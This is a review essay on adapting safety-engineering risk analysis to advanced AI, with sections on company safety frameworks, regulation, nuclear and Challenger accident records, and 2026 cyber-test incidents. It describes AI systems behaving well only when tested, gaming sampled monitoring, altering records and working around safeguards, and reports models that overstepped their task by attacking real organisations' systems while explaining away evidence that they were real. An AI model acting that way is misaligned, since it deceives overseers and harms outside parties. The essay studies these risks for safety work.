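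Barrett and colleagues found their method straightforward to apply and many of their prompts relevant. But they wrote both the prompts and the example themselves, and they did not compare the method with others. They do not claim that it finds every hazard.

All these schemes adapt methods that rest on four assumptions, which advanced AI can violate: a machine can be divided into parts, the parts fail independently, the machine behaves the same in use as it did during the analysis, and it does not work around its safeguards.

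### Systems without separable parts

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, does not split into parts as a power grid does, despite the efforts of researchers who study its internal mechanisms. It has no "planning" component that an engineer could remove and test.

An AI product has parts besides the model, such as document stores, software tools and permissions, but it can fail without any one of them failing. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and makes a wrong repair.

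If assessors imagine one aspect at its maximum while the others stay fixed, they may describe a system that nobody will build, because training that improves a model's reasoning may also improve its programming and persuasion. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore include an optional step in which assessors examine pairs of aspects. They note that some dangers require a combination of three, such as strong reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. The number of combinations grows too fast to check them all, so for these they rely on dangers that people already know or can think of.

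The other two groups mostly treat the model as a single component. Barrett and colleagues examine what information and commands pass between the model and its controller, and Pan and colleagues add checks on the model's tools and memory. This approach is usually more practical because engineers can inspect a permission or a command, but it gives them little help in predicting what the model will do.

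### Failures that happen together

An attacker may need several steps to do serious damage, and those steps are rarely statistically independent. Touzet and colleagues describe two attempts in 2025 to quantify how AI helps with cyber attacks. Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one particular step. Rodriguez and colleagues identified the steps that hold attackers back most and measured how much AI lowers the cost of carrying them out. An analyst would still have to combine the steps to get the probability of harm from either result.

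An invented example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose an attack has three steps and experts give each a 20% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Now suppose the experts are really unsure how skilled the model is. There is an even chance that it is skilled and each step succeeds 38% of the time, or unskilled and each succeeds 2% of the time. The average for each step is still 20%, but the whole attack now succeeds with probability

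0.5 × 0.38³ + 0.5 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.027

This is more than three times as high, because one model carries out all three steps and its skill affects each of them. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for such cases. These are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. The diagram shows which events are assumed to affect each other, but analysts still have to supply the probabilities.

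The same problem affects safeguards in which one AI agent checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They advise developers to measure the rate of joint failure directly instead of multiplying the agents' separate failure rates.

Records of systems in use can mislead in a similar way. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode on California roads. For Waymo, one of the four, the rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the improvement could have been due to chance.

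At the scale of a society, the biggest shared cause of failure may be the AI model itself, if hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same one. Wisakanto and colleagues say the most crucial need in estimating uncertainty is for methods that address correlated failures across several AI systems, but they leave those methods to future research. Governments can already ask which essential services depend on the same model, because they can identify a shared dependency without knowing how often it fails.

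### Results that go out of date

Engineers expect a tested relay to behave much the same once they install it. But an AI system can behave differently after the analysis because its developer retrains it, its users connect a new tool, or the world no longer resembles its training data. Some systems also make lasting changes to themselves based on their experience.

Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as valid only for the exact configuration tested. When anyone changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow, engineers should document the change and retest the affected parts. They would treat every lasting self-update as a repair, which engineers must check again before relying on the system. In the PRA scheme, assessors record the version and state whether their estimate covers a single build or a series of models. A sudden rise in a measured danger, such as a model's ability to deceive,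 would trigger a new assessment.

This works well for a new tool or a new permission. It works less well for the model, which lacks separable parts, so it is hard to tell what a change has affected. In the chat-monitoring example, adding one keyword to the agent's instructions could make it flag too many chats or lower its overall accuracy. The cautious response is to repeat the whole analysis after every significant change, but a broad assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. If developers update a model faster than assessors can analyze it, the assessment will always describe an older version.

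An AI system that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. Barrett and colleagues list this as one way a controller can misjudge an AI. Repeating the same tests more often would not correct the error.

### Systems that work around their safeguards

Like the terrorists in the bioterrorism model, an AI system may respond to a safeguard in ways that make the safeguard more likely to fail. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

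In the chat-monitoring example, staff check a sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent wrongly ignores 100 chats a day and staff check a random 5% of all chats (both numbers are invented). They will find about five errors. But if the agent can predict which chats they will check and performs well only on those, they will find none, even if they double the sample. Making the sample unpredictable would help. Barrett and colleagues also consider an agent that alters the records to make its decisions look right. The countermeasure is a record the agent cannot edit.

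Pan and colleagues generalise this into a design rule that an agent may learn good principles in training, but its permissions and the monitor that enforces them must be outside its control. They recommend restricting an agent's authority as one would restrict an untrusted account on a computer network. This removes many easy ways around a safeguard, but a more capable system may find others that the designers did not think to close.

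Touzet and colleagues reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for events that must not happen. They want the same for AI, to give firmer guarantees against the worst dangers. Because developers cannot prove that today's opaque models meet such requirements, Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

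Barrett and colleagues do not know whether STPA would work for an AI far more capable than people, but they think trying it would still be useful. If analysts try to draw a control structure for such a system and find that no effective one exists, they have learned that nobody should build the system.

The older methods can still suit some AI systems. An ordinary FMEA would work for a customer-service chatbot that quotes the wrong fare, because the chatbot does not resist correction. The fourth assumption becomes dangerous when a system can act on its own and model the people who oversee it, and such systems could also do the most harm.

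### Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

Some people who fear losing control of AI expect a sudden event, in which a powerful system escapes from its developer and quickly takes control. Others expect people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take those decisions back. Chin treats the two as separate classes of catastrophe.

Fault trees and event trees suit sudden harm, because it gives the analyst a top event or a first event to start from. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project page for the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) scheme, lists several first events for AI, including a hostile user bypassing a model's restrictions and a sudden jump in capability. Harm that accumulates slowly may have neither a top event nor a first event.

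Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes biased diagnoses for one group of patients. Each error does limited harm, but the errors add up. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same group gets worse care across hospitals. Doctors adapt their practice to the system and come to rely on it, which makes the bias harder to correct. The result is a nationwide public health problem with no single identifiable accident.

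A short assessment period can hide this kind of harm. The PRA workbook suggests a period of one year or five years. Suppose 5% of the people who could run an essential service without AI leave each year and nobody replaces them. An assessor who looks one year ahead each time will see only a small loss. After 14 years, fewer than half of those people remain, since 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

Analysts can draw a fault tree for a slow change by first choosing a threshold that turns it into an event, such as "the country's hospitals cannot treat emergencies for a week without the AI system". The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but officials can measure how close the country is to reaching it.

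Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear pathways, and STPA and similar methods for pathways with feedback loops and cascades. Chin classes the use of AI to make biological weapons as linear. This fits the steps up to the release of a pathogen, but not the epidemic afterwards, because each infected person can infect several others. A single danger may therefore need both kinds of method.

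STPA helps explain how control decays. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that know they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so, and governments that relax safety rules after a few years without accidents, which may only have been luck. They recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses and formal reviews of system changes to prevent new ones. But their detailed work covers one loop with a human controller. They leave systems with no single controller for later work, although this is the usual situation when a whole society slowly becomes dependent on AI.

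The two kinds of catastrophe can also combine. Leveson, whose work Barrett and colleagues build on, observed that weaknesses in a control system often accumulate until an event exposes several at once. Investigators then tend to focus on that event. An event tree that starts from the event has the same bias, because a society with enough trained people and working alternatives might have survived it easily. To find the slower danger, analysts would also have to measure, year after year, how well the society can still manage without the AI.

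## Interviews and documents: what AI developers do in practice

These methods can prevent failures only if the companies that build AI use them. The evidence on whether they do comes from interviews with their staff and from documents they publish.

### Thirty practitioners

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewees worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (software that learns from data), such as discrimination against a group of users. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers.

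Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review. Staff usually began by mapping possible harms, which they did by reading about similar technologies and brainstorming. Engineers designed and ran new fairness and robustness tests for each project. The interviewees had no common definition of risk. Some meant harm to people, while others meant a breach of the company's published principles or a violation of human rights. After a launch, the companies had no rigorous way to discover new harms and relied on users, journalists or outside auditors to report them.

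The interviewer then explained FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and STPA, using a new surgical technique, for about five minutes each. The interviewees had ten minutes per method to discuss how they would apply it to a system they knew. They strongly agreed that such methods would add structure their work lacked. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what those people could lose. They found it easy to name failure modes but doubted they could name them all. They also had trouble dividing a model into functions, and some asked how either method could work for a language model, which has no single defined use.

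Most of the obstacles interviewees named were organizational and had little to do with the methods. Companies judge product teams by what they launch and research teams by what they publish, and a risk review can delay both. Where reviews were optional, some teams skipped them. It was often unclear who should check a shared component such as a dataset, and the people who found a problem did not always have the authority to fix it. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing how a product could go wrong. A product manager thought that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and dramatically change their incentives.

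The favourable reactions are weak evidence that the methods would work, because they were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. People who already want clearer guidance will also probably welcome almost any structure. The accounts of obstacles deserve more weight because the interviewees dealt with them every day, although confidentiality limited what some could disclose. Martelaro and colleagues' earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, also found that the pace of the industry and a lack of incentives were obstacles.

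All these interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, and long before companies sold AI agents that work on their own for hours. They dealt mainly with harm to users and social groups, and hardly at all with catastrophes. They therefore can't show how developers now look for societal-scale risks. Rismani and colleagues called for case studies of both methods, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has since done part of that work by applying STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

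### Why an influential list left out FMEA

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. From more than 100 techniques they chose ten, including STPA but not FMEA.

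They excluded many methods that engineers had first developed to assess hardware reliability, for two reasons. They assumed that hardware failures matter much less than other causes of an AI catastrophe. They also thought that AI and its risks might be too complex for these methods, though they accepted that most of the methods work for more than hardware. They had a similar objection to using fault trees and event trees alone, which reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to straight chains of yes-or-no events.

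The first reason is a weak objection to FMEA because most of the failure modes in the radiotherapy analysis were human or procedural. The second is stronger, and one researcher Rismani and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty with large models, where the boundaries between functions disappear.

Later authors have mostly accepted the difficulty but have not ruled out the method. Touzet and colleagues applied FMEA to a model's alignment training, and Pan and colleagues built a worksheet for AI agents. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list FMEA among the standard techniques for finding sources of risk, but warn that frontier AI strains all these techniques because engineers developed them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour.

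Koessler and Schuett also said developers should reconsider the excluded methods if hardware is used to control AI, if AI becomes part of critical infrastructure, or if one AI system has to control another that is dangerous. Google DeepMind was already planning for the last case by February 2025, when it proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Such a monitor can crash, lose part of its input or raise an alarm that nobody reads. An FMEA is well suited to finding such failures, even if it reveals little about the model.

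### What the companies say they do

Most leading developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will recognise a dangerous model and respond to it. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in these documents, but none describes a systematic method for identifying hazards.

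Anthropic's framework of March 2025 gives one of the fuller descriptions of method. For each dangerous capability level, Anthropic commits to making a compelling case that it has mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models", meaning combinations of an actor, a route of attack, the missing capabilities that hold the attacker back, and a type of harm. It also commits to showing that no threat model it has left out carries substantial risk. Google DeepMind says it starts from a severe harm, analyses "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause it, and then defines the minimal set of capabilities the model would need.

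DeepMind's procedure resembles a fault tree, and its minimal set of capabilities resembles a minimal cut set. Like a fault tree, the procedure covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote both statements and find them inadequate. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers warn of human extinction from AI, but it represents only the three writers' own views. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025: those of the four companies and a draft by xAI.

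They argue, contrary to DeepMind, that there may be no single minimal set of capabilities. A model could help someone engineer a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill, or excellent planning and delegation. In fault-tree terms, the same top event has several minimal cut sets, and a company that tests for only one may miss the others. A fault tree can include them all, so the objection is about whether the analysis is complete.

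Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. They call this an obvious counter-example to the company's promise that no omitted threat carries substantial risk. The criticism is hard to answer because Anthropic's promise and its explanation for the omission appear in the same document, though they credit the company with disclosing the gap.

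Their broader complaint is that the companies list individual risks and never estimate the total. They want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that its tests will miss one, and the chance that its safeguards will be inadequate. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each of these chances is 10%, assuming that the earlier steps have gone well. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one step fails is

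1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.27

Making the safeguards twice as reliable would lower the total only to about 23%, because they target the listed dangers and may do nothing about others.

Any real numbers from the companies would be very uncertain, as the official estimates for the Kansas laboratory were. But outside reviewers could expose the problems with those estimates only because the government had published its figures. Collman and colleagues similarly argue that if companies published their numbers, people could dispute them.

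They also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. Readers can accept the criticism of the lists without sharing that belief. Gaps in the public documents, however, may not reflect gaps in the companies' real plans. Koessler and Schuett strongly suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had unpublished classifications of risk. A company may likewise keep a detailed failure analysis secret, for instance because it would help attackers. The interviews suggest that a company may also publish a procedure that its staff have no time to follow.

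### Gaps between company practice and established methods

Ziosi and colleagues cover newer documents and more of the research literature. They compare frontier AI with established risk management at each stage, from planning to countermeasures. Their 29 authors include several who developed the AI methods described earlier, such as Wisakanto and Chin, so they are not neutral about whether developers need such methods. They also chose to look for unsolved problems, which makes the field look worse than an even-handed survey would. Several of the differences they describe bear directly on failure analysis:

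| Task | Established industries | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Limit the likelihood and severity of harm | Set levels of capability that trigger safeguards |
| Choose a point of comparison | Compare risk before and after countermeasures with fixed criteria | Often compare with an earlier model, a competitor's model or human performance |
| Judge the whole system | Combine the separate risks | Mostly judge each risk separately |
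| Judge countermeasures | Use long operating experience | Have little experience to use |

US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold sets no such limit on frequency. It describes what a model can do, and an analyst still needs to know who would use that capability, for what, and what would stop them.

Judging new models against those already available can hide a growing danger. Suppose companies adopted a hypothetical rule that let them release any model at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. After ten releases, the danger could be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as great, although every company had followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this effect and add that companies do not share a common baseline.

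Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Company frameworks focus more on what a model can do and how it tends to behave than on the tools it can use and the setting in which it works. This is unfortunate, because the older methods handle tools and settings best. Ziosi and colleagues class these two gaps as failures to apply existing knowledge, and unknown risks and complex interactions as a problem for established risk management itself. Hiring experienced safety engineers would therefore probably help more with the two gaps than with unknown risks and complex interactions.

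Outsiders know least about AI that a company uses only internally. Companies often use their most advanced systems this way first, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suggest that companies may largely lack internal rules for deciding on such use. If so, even a careful analysis before public release could come too late to prevent some failures.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the law treats as posing a *systemic risk*. The Act's obligations for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them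 a year later.

As Ziosi and colleagues describe the code, companies that sign it must model how a risk from their AI could lead to harm. They must also estimate the risk, which they may express as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. Under certain conditions, they must involve independent outside assessors. They must give their reasons for releasing a model and monitor it after release.

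This is a substantial amount of analysis, but a company could do all of it without using FMEA, STPA or any other structured search for failure modes. Risk modelling starts from an already identified risk and traces it forward to the harm, so a company could do it well and still miss other risks.

The requirement could become stricter without being reworded, because signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. If structured searches became normal among developers, regulators could reasonably expect them from everyone. Developers would first have to decide what to search for, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it is still unclear which hazardous events they should identify for a frontier AI system.

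Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

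On 3 December 2026, the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

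Much will depend on how independent the auditors are. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They also report that auditors who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks that deeper access would reveal.

The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not include a structured search for failure modes either. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work, not to find out which are missing.

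## The accident record: what was predicted and what happened

Interviews and company documents show how developers intend to handle failures. Accidents are a harder test, because people can compare them with analysts' predictions. Enough reactor cores have melted to check the predicted rates. The space shuttle and AI systems have had too few accidents for that, but investigators have worked out in detail how particular failures got past the people responsible for preventing them.

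### How often reactor cores have melted

Commercial nuclear reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted during that time, or one for every 1,906 reactor-years. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), three at Fukushima in Japan (2011), and one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

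Regulators and manufacturers had expected much lower rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep each plant's estimated rate of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Manufacturers claim far lower rates for their newer designs. Areva estimated one in 1.4 million for its EPR, and Westinghouse estimated one in 2 million for its AP1000.

Eight accidents could be bad luck. To find out how much bad luck the manufacturers' estimates would require, Raju used a Bayesian test, which starts with a range of possible accident rates and uses the record to work out how probable each one is. He assumed that accidents strike independently at a constant rate λ, so that the probability of *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is

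(λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) ÷ n!

Before looking at the record, he treated every rate as equally likely. The record then makes some rates more probable than others. For a claimed rate λ₀ so low that λ₀T is far below 1, the probability that the true rate is no higher than the claim comes to about

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (n + 1)!

If all reactors had been as safe as Areva estimated the EPR to be, the expected number of accidents worldwide by 2012 (λ₀T) would have been about 0.0108. There were eight, and given that record, the probability that the true accident rate is as low as Areva's estimate is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

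Raju also tries counting Fukushima as one accident, for a total of six, although he calls this incorrect because three reactors melted down. Three is the right count for calculating the rate per reactor-year. But his test assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns by disabling 12 of the site's 13 backup generators, so six is the better total for the test.

A defender of the industry could go further. The Saint-Laurent accidents melted little fuel, and Chernobyl and Greifswald were Soviet designs. That leaves Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The table applies Raju's method to all three counts:

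| Accidents counted | Observed rate per reactor-year | Probability that the true rate is one in 10,000 or lower | Probability that it is as low as the EPR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | One in 1,906 | 3 in 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Six (Fukushima once) | One in 2,541 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Two (Three Mile Island, Fukushima once) | One in 7,600 | 1 in 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last row understates the accident rate, because it drops four accidents but keeps all the years that the excluded kinds of reactor ran. Even so, the manufacturers' figures cannot describe the reactors that have operated. Whether the record contradicts the regulator's goal of one in 10,000 depends on which accidents should be counted.

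Areva made its estimate for a new design, so old reactors may be a poor guide to it. Raju tried to allow for this by assuming that the accident rate fell exponentially as the industry gained experience, by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Under this assumption, the probability that the EPR estimate was right rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still negligible. He concludes that improvements over time cannot make the estimates plausible.

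That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the factor of 50. If the rate fell fiftyfold and still averaged one in 1,906, today's rate would be about one in 24,000. The EPR estimate is almost 60 times lower than that, so his model could hardly have supported the estimate whatever Areva had built. A fairer test of the method would compare the record with the estimates that analysts made for the same reactors before any of them melted. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 provides some evidence of this kind. Its core-melt rate, one in 20,000 reactor-years, would have meant less than one melt in 15,247 reactor-years if it had held worldwide.

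Raju shows that experience does not support such low estimates. To be 95% confident that the EPR estimate was right, engineers would need about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, which would take 400 reactors more than 10,000 years. National records are much shorter. Indian officials called their safety record impeccable after about 335 reactor-years. India had reached 394 by the time Raju wrote, but it would have had a 67% chance of getting that far without a major accident even if its true accident rate were one per 1,000 reactor-years.

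Raju adds that reactor suppliers do not seem to trust their own figures. They resisted an Indian law that could make them pay part of the compensation after an accident, up to about 25 billion rupees. At the claimed accident rate for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, one in 10 million, insuring the full amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year. The suppliers' resistance is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the statistics, because a supplier might accept the estimate and still refuse a liability that could bankrupt it, or fear that a later government would ignore the limit.

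### When the analysis itself may be wrong

There is a more general reason to distrust very small estimates, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. When analysts calculate that a disaster has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, they mean that it has this chance if their analysis is sound. The chance that anybody should act on also includes the possibility that it isn't. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for "the analysis is sound", the full probability is

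P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the analysis has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or 1.1 in 10,000.

The total risk is about 1.1 in 10,000, which is 11 times the analysts' estimate, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If the analysts refined their estimate from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the total would fall only to 1 in 10,000. If outside reviewers instead halved the chance of an error, the total would fall to about 0.6 in 10,000. Once an estimate is very small, checking the analysis is more useful than refining the estimate further.

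A risk estimate can be far off because of an error in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. By Raju's account, the Boeing 787's batteries were predicted to vent once in 10 million flight hours but vented twice in 52,000.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg apply the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions could create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the planet. A critic could object that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered this objection by pointing out that very dense stars would have trapped the fast black holes too, and such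 stars still exist.

A flaw in the collider's safety argument would not in itself be a reason to expect a black hole, so the 1% in the earlier example would be far too high here. But even a tiny chance matters when a disaster could kill everyone. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the combined chance would be one in a billion. For a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of eight lives. Separate safety arguments lower the combined chance, provided the same mistake in physics would not invalidate them all.

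The weak point of the formula is that somebody has to supply the chance of error and the risk if there is one. Both can easily be guesses, and a person who wants to stop a project can always guess high. The accident record helps with the second number. Someone who is 90% sure of Areva's analysis, and who would otherwise expect the historical rate of one in 1,906, should put the EPR's risk at

0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,400,000) + 0.1 × (1 ÷ 1,906) ≈ 1 in 19,000

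This is about 75 times Areva's figure, even for a reader who mostly believes Areva. It also meets the American goal of one in 10,000. Engineered pandemics and highly capable AI systems have no historical rate to put into the formula, so the answer depends almost entirely on the guess.

### Three causes, and the shuttle's booster joint

An accident rate doesn't explain why the analysts failed to prevent any particular accident. There are three possible causes, and they need different remedies:

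- **Not listed.** Nobody wrote down the failure mode. More analysts, or a wider boundary, might have helped.
- **Listed but misjudged.** Analysts knew of the failure mode but got its likelihood or effect wrong. Tests and outside review are the remedy.
- **Listed but not acted on.** The analysis was good enough, and people with authority left the danger in place. Better analysis would not have changed this.

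Fukushima was partly a case of misjudgement. Raju notes that in January 2011, two months before the tsunami, an industry body called the World Nuclear Association dismissed the idea that a core melt with a breach of containment could cause a major radiological disaster at any Western reactor. The association had considered the failure but was wrong about its effect.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is mainly known as a failure to act. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced it to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The boosters were built in segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep the hot gas inside, the second as a backup. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring loose. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center,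 reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He repeated the objection in memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the commission found no reply to the memos.

On 24 November 1980 NASA put the joint on its Critical Items List, the register of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, in category 1R. The R stands for redundancy, meaning a working backup. Yet according to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall removed the R on 17 December 1982. The new entry gave the failure mode as a leak at the joint and its effect as the loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew, which is what happened in the accident three years later.

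NASA's rules required such a system to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. NASA approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Officials had changed the joint's category but still believed it had a backup. Glynn Lunney, a program manager involved in the approval, told the commission he had assumed there would be one most of the time. Some documents at Marshall and at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, still listed the joint as 1R (redundant) long afterwards.

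Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the booster joints in flight. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and reported that an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. Based on that margin of 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, NASA recorded that the problem did not constrain future launches.

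The leak test, one of the countermeasures, was probably making the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks, and engineers came to suspect that the air blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach a ring. In the first nine flights, tested mostly at lower pressures, inspectors found one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the standard test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had burned rings or escaping gas in those joints.

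When the analysts debated the backup ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the shape of the joint but not how cold affects rubber. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C). On 28 January 1986 Challenger lifted off with its joints at 31 °F (−1 °C), a joint leaked, and all seven crew members died. The list of possible failures had included a leak but not cold as a cause, managers had misjudged the backup, and nobody with the authority to ground the shuttle had done so.

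The form that NASA used may have encouraged this, because for each critical item it required engineers to write a "Rationale for Retention", an argument for keeping the part as it was. For this joint they cited successful tests and the good record of the Titan, an older rocket with a similar joint. The National Research Council's 1988 audit, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*, found that the list of critical items served to justify accepting designs as they were.

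NASA had good reason to grant waivers, because every spacecraft has parts without a backup and the shuttle could never have flown if each one had grounded it. But most critical items had not come back from flight burned, as this joint had. If the waiver had lapsed automatically when that happened, someone would have had to justify the joint again, this time with the damaged ring as evidence.

### One open connection, four companies

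In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organisations during safety tests. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems, apparently without taking any information. The headlines made it seem that four developers had independently lost control of their systems.

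All four had used the same testing company, Irregular. In its exercises, a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing. OpenAI (2026) describes the same mistake in its tests with Irregular. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

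So the companies did share a mistaken assumption, that Irregular's test environment was sealed. Other incidents that summer had different causes:

| Test | Whose models | Was the internet connection open? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes, by mistake |
| OpenAI's own test, which ended in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face | OpenAI | No; the models got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about |
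| Exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, on purpose, but without explicit rules for using it |

As with Fukushima, the right count depends on what is being estimated. Someone estimating how often test environments fail should count Irregular's mistake once, but someone estimating how many developers a single supplier can expose should count the four developers exposed. Constantin concludes that the incident was mainly about managing a supplier and much less about what the models can do.

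Anthropic first took a similar view, and in July considered its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that view in September, after Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January, and had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems then ran. When Anthropic gave the model clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

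These experiments are good evidence that the model's behavior contributed to the damage, along with the open connection. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A cautious model in the same misconfigured test would have done less damage. Anthropic is investigating its own product, but self-interest is unlikely to explain this finding because it is less flattering to the company than its first one.

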